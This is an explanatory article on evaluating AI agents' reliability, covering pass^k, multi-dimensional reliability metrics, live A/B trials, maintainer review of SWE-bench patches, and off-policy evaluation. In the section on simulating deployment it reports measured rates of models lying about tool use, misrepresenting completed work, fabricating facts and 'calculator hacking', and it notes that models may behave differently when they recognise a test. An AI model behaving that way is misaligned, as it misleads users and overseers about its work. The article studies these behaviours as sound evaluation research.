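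pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, separates these two agents. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, credits the measure to τ-bench. If an agent solves a given task with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then all k runs succeed with probability pᵏ. Testers average this over the tasks. For four attempts, the patchy agent gets (8 × 1 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.80 and the erratic agent gets 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

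pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, puts them in the opposite order. The patchy agent still gets 0.80, but the erratic agent gets 1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.998. This is the better measure when failed attempts cost little and somebody can pick out the good one, as when a programmer runs a test suite on four candidate patches. It's a poor measure for refunds, since the airline can't issue four and keep the correct one.

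The two agents are also the extreme cases. For any agent with success rate J,

Jᵏ ≤ pass^k ≤ J

The lower limit holds because an average of k-th powers is never smaller than the k-th power of the average, and the upper limit holds because pᵏ never exceeds p. A developer who knows only that an agent's success rate is 80% therefore can't tell where its pass^4 falls between 0.41 and 0.80.

### Estimating both measures from a few runs

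In practice the tester doesn't know p, only that c of n runs passed. Raising c/n to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average. With a single run that happens to pass, it would put pass^k at 1 for every k. A better method is to draw k of the n recorded runs at random, without putting any back, and calculate how often all of them, or at least one of them, would be passes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

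pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions of the test. The first is unbiased because any k runs have probability pᵏ of all passing, and the formula averages over every set of k runs. The same argument works for pass@k.

If a task has eight passes in ten runs and k is 4, there are 210 ways to choose four of the ten runs and 70 ways to choose four of the eight passes, so pass^4 is 70/210 ≈ 0.33. Only two runs failed, so any four must include a pass and pass@4 is 1.00. This estimate of pass^4 is lower than the erratic agent's true 0.41, but other sets of ten runs would contain nine or ten passes and give 0.60 or 1.00. Over many sets, the estimates average out to 0.41.

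### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

pass^k covers only repetition under identical conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define a broader set of twelve metrics, modelled on how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. They group them into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and score each metric from 0 to 1.

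*Consistency* is about whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Outcome consistency starts from p̂, the share of a task's runs that pass. The variance of pass-or-fail results is p̂(1 − p̂), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs pass. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) = (2p̂ − 1)²

which the tester averages over tasks. The patchy agent scores 1, because each task's p̂ is either 1 or 0. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. (That is its score with unlimited runs. With five runs per task, luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are, and the erratic agent scores about 0.49 on average.) According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for the project, an earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task whose runs were not unanimous, until four readers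 pointed out the mistake.

Outcome consistency is also as high for consistent failure as for consistent success. An agent that fails every task in every run scores 1, but its pass^k is 0.

Two further metrics compare trajectories. The tester counts how often each type of action occurs in each run and compares every pair of runs by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the proportions are identical. The distributional score is 1 minus the average divergence. For the sequence score, the tester counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list, and again subtracts the average from 1. Suppose one run of the flight change goes "look up, search, rebook, refund" and another goes "search, look up, rebook, refund". The distributional score is 1 because both runs contain the same actions. The sequence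 score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

Resource consistency measures how similar an agent's spending, time and tool calls are from run to run. The tester divides each resource's standard deviation across runs by its mean, averages these ratios, and takes exp(−average). If the average ratio is 0.3, the score is about 0.74.

*Robustness* compares accuracy under some stress with accuracy under normal conditions:

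R = min(accuracy under stress / normal accuracy, 1)

Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness separately for failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when customers word their requests differently has a prompt robustness of 0.75 (60/80).

To measure *predictability*, the tester shows the agent its full history after each run and asks it to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that it succeeded. Other methods, such as reading the probabilities inside the model, may work better, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that most customers of commercial models have no access to them.

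Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches actual success. The tester sorts the runs into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one successful and one failed run in which the successful run got the higher rating, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier metric combines the two:

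P = 1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the erratic agent can't tell its good runs from its bad ones, the best it can do is to state 80% every time. Its calibration is then perfect, its discrimination is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.84. The airline still has no idea which refunds to check.

*Safety* has two parts. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each trajectory and lists violations of rules such as "charge the correct amount" and "verify the customer's identity". Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For harm severity, the tester gives each violating task the weight of its worst violation (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), averages those weights and subtracts the result from 1. The safety score is

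S = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

which multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the breach is on average.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is the average of its outcome, trajectory and resource parts. Robustness is the average of its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier score alone.

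Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average hides rare disasters. If safety were a fourth equal part, an agent that did something catastrophic in 1% of tasks would lose only 0.0025 points. They recommend treating safety as a hard requirement that good scores elsewhere can't offset. This seems right, but their safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a severe violation in 2% of tasks gets 0.98, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 8%. An airline should therefore look at the list of severe violations as well as the safety score.

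### Typos and broken tools

Rabanser and colleagues applied these metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, each with a short correct answer. They also used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, keeping only those in which an earlier check had found no errors. Each agent did every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

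To test prompt robustness, GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways that imitate hasty typing, with abbreviations, fragments and occasional typos. In τ-bench, the simulated customer also kept the same style for the rest of the conversation. The rewrites are meant to preserve a task's meaning, but they can change its difficulty. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version mentions France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

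The environment test changed the format of the data but not its content. For example, the departure time "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber". These changes should barely affect an agent that reads the record sensibly.

For the fault test, a program sat between the agent and its tools and selected 20% of calls for simulated faults. Most were timeouts, server errors, rate-limit errors and lost connections, and a few were truncated, garbled or empty replies. In the published pseudocode, however, the program also retried each selected call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent therefore received a fault in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2% of calls. In a run with ten calls, it would have less than a one-in-five chance of seeing any fault.

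Most agents scored close to 1 on fault robustness, and Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents handle technical failures well but have trouble with rephrasing. This would be much less surprising if most runs contained no failure for the agent to handle. The researchers do say that their faults and format changes cover only part of what agents encounter in real use.

### Slow gains, on an awkward scale

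The main finding of Rabanser and colleagues is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over about two years of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 0.89 reliability and 79.5% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 0.79 and 62.8% on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's small set of tools gives agents fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does.

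Progress in reliability lags progress in accuracy, but by less than it appears from the raw scores, because the scales differ. On the tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, the least accurate agent passes 16.7% of tasks but already has a reliability of 0.69. The most accurate passes 80.0% and has a reliability of 0.85. The raw gap in accuracy is about four times the gap in reliability. As a share of the distance from the weaker agent's score to a perfect one, the gaps are 76% for accuracy and 52% for reliability.

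The individual metrics are more informative than the total. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists them for every agent, and four of the 15 show how differently they can behave:

| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
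| Highest overall reliability | 68.5% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Lowest accuracy | 12.9% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

When GPT-4o rewords the questions, the agent with the highest overall reliability keeps only 77% of its accuracy, falling from 68.5% to about 53%. That drop would make it unreliable for an airline, whose customers word their requests in many ways. Across all 15 agents, prompt robustness on GAIA ranges from 0.66 to 1.00. The newest models usually do somewhat better, and most of them lose little accuracy on τ-bench, where an agent has only a few possible actions even when it misreads a request.

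A better-calibrated agent can also be worse at discrimination, which is telling its successes from its failures. The most accurate agent scores 0.79 on calibration against 0.38 for the least accurate one, but 0.57 against 0.73 on discrimination. More widely, Rabanser and colleagues find that calibration has improved clearly in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Discrimination matters more to an airline that wants to send doubtful cases to a clerk. If the agent's confidence ranks its runs well, clerks can check the least confident fifth even when the stated percentages are far off. The airline can estimate only how many mistakes to expect if the ranking is close to random, as when every run gets a well-calibrated 80%.

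Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. But some of the difference probably comes from the metric, because an agent that fails repeatedly also counts as consistent. The least accurate agent in the table, at 12.9% accuracy, matches the most accurate one on outcome consistency, and nearly all of its consistency must come from repeated failure. The metric can't explain the whole difference, since another agent with only 25.7% accuracy scored 0.89 on the distributional comparison of trajectories, which shows that its runs did resemble each other.

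Agents also chose similar types of action from run to run but put them in different orders. On the tracker, distributional scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 and sequence scores from 0.58 to 0.78. Rabanser and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in planning. But some gap is inevitable, because reordering actions lowers only the sequence score. Reordering also did no harm in the flight example.

The safety results are more encouraging because recent models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for all models.

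Princeton reran the study after closing three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including copies of the answer file on the web. As of late November 2026, though, the tracker has no model newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The slow gains therefore apply to models up to May 2026, and the current generation may be better or worse.

### Applying several stresses at once

Rabanser and colleagues test each stress separately. Real customers may type badly on a day when the booking system is also failing, and an agent that copes with either problem may not cope with both. Gupta's ReliabilityBench covers such combinations with a *reliability surface*:

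R(k, ε, λ) = E[pass^k on tasks reworded at level ε, with faults at level λ]

ε is how heavily the tester has altered the instructions, and λ is roughly the probability of a fault per tool call. At ε = 0.1, the tester substitutes synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements. At ε = 0.2, the tester adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and mid-task corrections such as "no, make that Friday". Gupta grades every run with an end-state check.

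Unlike the ratios of Rabanser and colleagues, R is the probability that k attempts in a row succeed under stated conditions, which a company might care about. It also doesn't reward consistent failure. But measuring R takes many runs. Testing three levels of rewording and two levels of faults already requires six times as many.

Gupta's experiment is small, with 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, two runs per setting, and two old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Gemini's pass rate fell from 96.9% on the original instructions to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. Gupta also compared two harnesses: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. The faults in this test did reach the agents, which recovered from 38 of 47 with ReAct and 35 of 52 with Reflexion. With so few tasks, this comparison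 is only suggestive.

Gupta also writes that single-run success rates overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%, but the gaps in the results by task type are smaller. For ReAct without faults, the largest gap was 12.5 percentage points, in travel and shopping, where the rate fell from 87.5% for one success to 75% for two in a row. That is close to what two independent runs would give (0.875² ≈ 0.77). Requiring more than two successes in a row would widen the gap.

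### Does capability make all this redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers could work on capability and let reliability follow only if agents reached perfect accuracy. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. But they point out that no current agent reaches perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks as agents improve.

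Because Jᵏ ≤ pass^k ≤ J, pass^k can differ less between agents as their success rate approaches 100%. Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can differ by up to 39 percentage points in pass^4. At a 99% success rate, pass^4 must lie between 96% and 99%. The critics are therefore right that pass^4 adds little to the success rate on benchmarks that agents have nearly solved. But an airline that handles 10,000 flight changes a month would still have 100 failures at 99%, and would want to know whether they are concentrated in one kind of booking that a clerk could take over.

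*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, without tools or a harness, on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single attempt, but scored 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

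So strong models still get some easy questions wrong. But Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, so the exam overstates how often models miss easy questions in general. Images also caused 73% of the wrong answers, and an agent working with a text database would avoid those errors.

Another objection is that variety can be a strength. A brainstorming agent that offers the same ideas every time is consistent but not useful, and an agent that tries several routes may get past an obstacle that stops one that always takes the same route. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise testers to leave out trajectory consistency where it doesn't suit the task. For the flight change, it would make more sense to drop trajectory consistency from the score and specify the only order that matters, which is that the customer agrees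 before the agent changes anything.

The weights are open to dispute too. On the tracker, a different agent leads on each of consistency, predictability and robustness, and the leader on robustness passes only half its tasks. The choice of weights therefore strongly affects which agent ranks first. Rabanser and colleagues call their choices subjective and tell users to look at the metrics that matter for their own application. This is good advice, and users who follow it will have little use for the overall score except as a headline figure.

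Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with only one harness, and they acknowledge that another could give a very different profile. This limitation is serious because the harness itself can make an agent more reliable. A harness that retries failed searches and blocks refunds until the customer agrees will raise the same model's scores for fault robustness and compliance. The results are best read as describing 15 models in two particular harnesses. The researchers plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are closer to what people use.

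In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) agree that average accuracy measures capability and not reliability, but argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. A score of 0.87 calculated from ratios and divergences is not a probability. Rabanser and colleagues reply that nobody can yet list the operating conditions for general-purpose agents or agree on what counts as failure, so researchers should measure what they can now and formalize it later.

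The reply is fair for an agent that browses the open web, but much weaker for one that changes flights for an airline. The airline knows its policy, its software and its usual requests, so it can define a failure and state the conditions. It could require a pass^4 of at least 0.95 on single-passenger changes, tested with customers' real spelling and the timeouts its booking system produces. It could also require that no run issue a refund without consent. Pan and colleagues add that such evidence applies only to the configuration tested. If the airline changes the model, the instructions or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change could affect.

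## The case for live trials, and how well offline scores predict them

Supporters of live trials doubt that anyone can list everything that matters in advance, even though an airline can define a failure and list its usual requests. Real users are vaguer than test writers expect. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a task that consists of a pasted error trace and the word "fix". The task comes from CursorBench, which the coding-tool maker Cursor modelled on how engineers prompt its agents.

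Real systems also fail in ways that a copy may not. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) reports live tests of five support agents at the digital bank Nubank. In one test, slightly fewer customers finished without human help because some calls to the language model failed. Some consequences also take time to appear. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) includes an interview with a team whose agent helps obtain insurance approvals. The team learns of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late.

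Many developers already evaluate their agents through live use. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had no benchmark and depended on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Their reasons were often practical, such as a lack of public data in regulated fields, so their choice doesn't show that a benchmark would have misled them. Even with real users, 63% of the 27 AI product companies in a survey reported in *AlphaEval* (2026) had low confidence that model updates improved their products.

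### Testing on real traffic

In a randomised comparison, or A/B test, the airline assigns each customer by chance to the old agent or the new one and compares the results. Chance evens out differences between the two groups of customers, but only if the groups are large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in success rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

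n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

customers. About 200 per version are enough to detect a rise from 80% to 90%, but a rise from 80% to 82% takes about 6,000. With 10,000 flight changes a month, the airline would need five weeks for that one comparison. Nor can it give both agents the identical case, as it could in a sandbox.

Every failure in a live test affects somebody, and live tests compete for traffic. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme at Meta in which each result takes seven days and a typical experiment covers only a few of the candidates that teams want to compare.

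Shadow running avoids the harm because the new agent only proposes actions on real requests, while a clerk or the old agent does the work. Strictly speaking, it is an offline test on fresh requests. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found related arrangements in use, including an agent that recommends repairs for engineers to carry out. In pure shadow running, however, the customer replies to the clerk, so once the new agent and the clerk disagree, the airline can't see how the customer would have responded to the new agent. Recorded runs have the same problem.

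A gradual release lets the agent act, but for only 1% of customers at first, then 5%, and so on. Some companies start with their own employees, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are nearby. Starting small limits the damage but can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000 conversations.

Live measures can mislead too. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues point out that a company can raise customers' satisfaction with its agent by passing difficult cases to humans. They therefore track satisfaction together with the *self-service rate*, the share of cases that customers finish without human help.

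### When users adapt to the agent

Even an offline test built from perfectly realistic requests can disagree with an A/B test, because people change what they ask once they learn what an agent can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyses this problem. Let V(q) be an agent's success rate on a mix of requests q. The offline test uses one mix for both agents, while in the A/B test each agent receives the mix that its own users send. The two results are related by

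live gap = offline gap + [V_new(q_new) − V_new(q)] − [V_old(q_old) − V_old(q)]

and they favour the same agent unless the bracketed terms outweigh the offline gap.

Suppose last month's requests were all simple flight changes, on which the new agent succeeds 85% of the time and the old one 80%. The new agent can also handle group bookings, with 60% success. Customers notice, and group bookings grow to 30% of its requests. Its live success rate is then 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 60% = 77.5%, below the old agent's 80%. The airline would be wrong to withdraw the new agent for that reason, since it does the old work better and some new work too. The number of problems solved per 1,000 customers would be a fairer measure than the success rate.

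*When Both Sides Adapt* advises platforms to rely on an offline ranking only if they have reason to think such shifts won't reverse it, and otherwise to run the live experiment. The evidence on how often these shifts reverse rankings is scattered.

### Would anyone accept the work?

SWE-bench accepts a patch if it passes the tests, but in a real project a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the shared code. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR paid four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that their projects had merged, without knowing which patches were written by people and which by models.

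Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test-based score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The 68% figure is based on 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include its uncertainty. From sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points.

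Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed this. Others were only badly written, and a human contributor would have revised them after a comment. The agents had no chance to revise, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what they can do. The study also wasn't a live trial, since the maintainers' decisions were hypothetical. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown.

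The gap also varies between models, so offline scores can rank them wrongly. METR found that GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the Anthropic models, a difference that test scores don't measure. Tran, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected satisfaction ratings from a platform with 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. On those ratings, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 came out in the opposite order to their benchmark results. Satisfaction doesn't establish correctness, though, since a developer may be pleased with code that fails a month later.

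Cursor's engineers noticed a similar mismatch between public benchmarks and developers' reactions, so they built CursorBench. According to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents*, the company also runs controlled live experiments to catch cases where its offline scores and developers' satisfaction differ.

Another response is to make the offline tasks more like paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The test is still offline and no client takes part, so the score doesn't show whether the agent would ask the right questions, respond well to a request for changes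 or keep the client's business. It also leaves out the cost of finding and repairing the other 59% of projects.

### Rerunning past conversations

OpenAI has tried to use conversations with one model to forecast how its successor will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took random ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, the same grader examined real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

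For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
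| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, but calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as predicted. Assuming GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that nothing would change, which is hard to improve on when most rates barely move. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer than that assumption for eight. The method was better at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, it was right about 12 of 13 in disallowed content, such as hate or extremism. OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts that had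 caused problems before, was right about seven.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that any remaining difference had to come from the test setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The imperfect copy of the working environment therefore mattered more here than changes in what users asked, which is encouraging because engineers can improve the copy.

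The reruns also look much more like real use than conventional tests do. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the reruns as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the runs in each conventional test. This is a considerable advantage if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

But each forecast covers one reply, and an agent's work usually takes many steps. The airline could use the method to estimate how often a new agent would promise a forbidden refund in its next message. The airline would have to simulate every later step to learn whether the customer eventually gets the right flight. Williams and colleagues have begun to do this for coding agents, using another model to simulate the tools' responses.

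### Offline scores beside randomised experiments

Meta has the largest of these collections of paired results, with 489 comparisons from 27 experiments on a tool-using assistant. Each candidate responded to a fixed set of 4,832 conversations. A classifier trained on past use estimated how likely the user was to come back within six hours. A formula fitted to earlier experiments then predicted the live effect on engagement from the classifier's score and three other facts known in advance.

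Li, Nath and colleagues applied this formula, unchanged, to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It predicted an improvement or a decline in 75 of them. The live results confirmed 58 of these predictions, were inconclusive for 17 and contradicted none. The live tests found 68 clear effects in all, so the formula missed ten. The classifier's score alone did far worse, with 31 of its 72 predictions in the wrong direction.

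Most of the improvement came from knowing whether the new model belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. All 31 wrong calls were comparisons between tiers. The formula got these right because past live experiments had shown whether such a change tends to raise or lower engagement. Among the 78 comparisons within a tier, the formula was right in 25 of its 42 calls, which is hardly better than the classifier alone. The offline score was most useful after live results had corrected it, which a company with no history of live tests couldn't have done.

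Five other offline evaluators at Meta, a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checks, did poorly on a shared set of 157 comparisons. The best had an F1 score (which combines the share of predicted effects that were real with the share of real effects found) of about 47%, against 72% for the calibrated method, and one scored zero. Engagement is also a doubtful measure of success, since a user may return within six hours because the first answer was wrong.

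Nubank's results are closer to the airline's situation. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four deployed versions of a support agent, and reported a high correlation between the average scores. But there were only four versions, and a language model graded both sets of conversations, so the correlation is between the grader's own scores and doesn't measure what happened to the customers.

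Their live tests are better evidence. After more than 16,000 simulated conversations with different models and settings, they chose a replacement model and tried it on real customers. The self-service rate rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. The simulation helped them find a good candidate. But under their procedure, candidates that fail the simulation don't reach customers, so the result can't show how many good ones the simulation rejected.

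*A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposes business strategies. A language model's overall scores for those strategies had a correlation of 0.67 with the A/B results, but the model was scoring written plans rather than agent runs.

A live result is good evidence about an offline score only if both tests compare the same things. In *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), the main offline tests compare models in the same harness, while the live test on the shopping service Taobao Live compares two harnesses. The 0.91% rise in product-page views in the live test is therefore weak evidence of whether those offline scores were right.

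### When a company could skip the live trial

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out what a company would need to know. The unit of evidence is a change to the product, such as a new prompt or model, with its offline effect and its live effect. One imaginary support team has records of 200 such changes. On average, an observed offline gain of x percentage points goes with a live gain of

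0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

points, and the actual live effects scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22. An offline gain of one point predicts a live gain of about 0.10, but with that much scatter there is still a one-in-three chance that the change does nothing or does harm. To bring the risk down to 10%, the team needs an offline gain of 2.94 points. Only 14% of changes reach that level, and another 6% score badly enough to drop without a trial. The remaining 80% still need an A/B test, even though the true offline effects in this example explain 60% of the variation in the true live effects.

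Noise would make this relationship look weaker than it is. In the team's records, the offline scores would seem to explain only 24% of the variation, so a weak correlation in a company's logs may partly reflect small experiments. Bias in the grader is more dangerous. If the grader passes good answers from the new version three percentage points less often than good answers from the old one, a true gain of two points can appear as a loss of 0.25. Adding more tasks reduces the uncertainty around that estimate but does not correct the bias.

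Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from 183 tests of news headlines. A language model rated how informative the headlines were. Its ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effect on clicks, and the rule sent every change to a live test. The data didn't involve agents, and informative headlines don't necessarily attract more clicks, so the result mainly illustrates what happens when the offline score measures the wrong thing.

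Once a company starts skipping live trials, it stops collecting the evidence that justified skipping them. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of the approved changes to an A/B test anyway.

For agents that carry out whole tasks, the published pairs of offline and live results are too few and too varied to show how offline scores generally translate into success in use. A decisive study would take perhaps 20 agents with different models and harnesses, including some that score poorly offline, and publish every agent's offline score in advance. It would then randomly assign real customers to the agents and check whether each customer got the right flight and the right refund, with no dispute in the following month.

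At 6,000 customers per agent, that would use up a year of the airline's flight changes. A few hundred per agent would be enough if the success rates were ten percentage points apart, but the airline would then have to give some customers an agent it expected to fail them more often. Having clerks approve each refund would reduce the harm, but the study would then measure the agent and the clerk together.

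## Can one agent's log show what another agent would have done?

Suppose the airline has records of 1,000 flight changes handled by its present agent, A, and wants to know how often a new agent, B, would have succeeded on the same requests. It might also want to know how often A would have succeeded if a stronger model had taken over partway through, such as when a customer disputed a fee. Step matching can't estimate either success rate, because it measures how often another agent would have chosen the same step as A. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how one decision-maker would perform, using data collected while another was making the decisions.

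A company with a good sandbox can run B and count the successes. Off-policy evaluation is for companies that have logs but no working copy of the environment.

### Replay

The simplest method is *replay*, which changes one step and assumes the rest of the run would have stayed the same. Developers often use it to test routers, which are programs that pick a model for each request, usually to save money. They collect every model's answer to every question once, then score a router by looking up the answers of the models it picks. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, accepts this method for single questions, because the question doesn't depend on which model the router picks.

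The assumption fails within a run. Once B asks about an evening flight, its conversation differs from A's, so the rest of A's log doesn't show how B's would continue.

### Weighting the logged runs

*Importance sampling* keeps A's runs intact but counts some of them more than others. The probability of a run is a product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its observations. Both agents face the same environment, so its factors cancel when we divide B's probability for a run by A's:

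w(τ) = ∏ π_B(aₜ | hₜ) / π_A(aₜ | hₜ)

B's expected score is then an average over A's runs:

J_B = E_A[w(τ) · R(τ)]

Nobody has to run B. The tester only needs the probability that each agent would give to the actions in the log.

For example, at a single decision, A asks for the customer's consent in half of its runs and rebooks immediately in the other half, while B would ask 90% of the time. In 100 logged runs, A succeeds in 45 of the 50 where it asks and 20 of the 50 where it doesn't, a success rate of 65%. The runs where A asks get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the others get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. B's estimated success rate is therefore (45 × 1.8 + 20 × 0.2)/100 = 85%, which is correct if asking makes the same difference for both agents.

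The price is that unequal weights waste data. A common measure of the loss is the effective number of runs,

n_eff = n / E[w²]

The weights average 1, so E[w²] is 1 if the agents are identical and grows as they differ more. In the example it is 1.64, so the 100 runs are about as informative as 61 equally weighted runs.

The loss multiplies over steps. Suppose A and B disagree mildly, so that the squared ratio averages 1.1 at each step. This happens, for example, if A chooses evenly between two actions and B chooses one of them 66% of the time. If the steps are independent, six steps give E[w²] = 1.1⁶ ≈ 1.8, and 1,000 logs have an effective sample size of about 560. Fifty steps give E[w²] = 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117, which reduces the effective sample size to about 9.

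Statisticians call this the curse of horizon. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that the estimate is right on average, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and no method avoids this in general without further assumptions. Random exploration in the logs doesn't solve the problem. If A picks at random between two actions at each step and B always takes a particular one, each step halves the share of logged runs that B could have produced.

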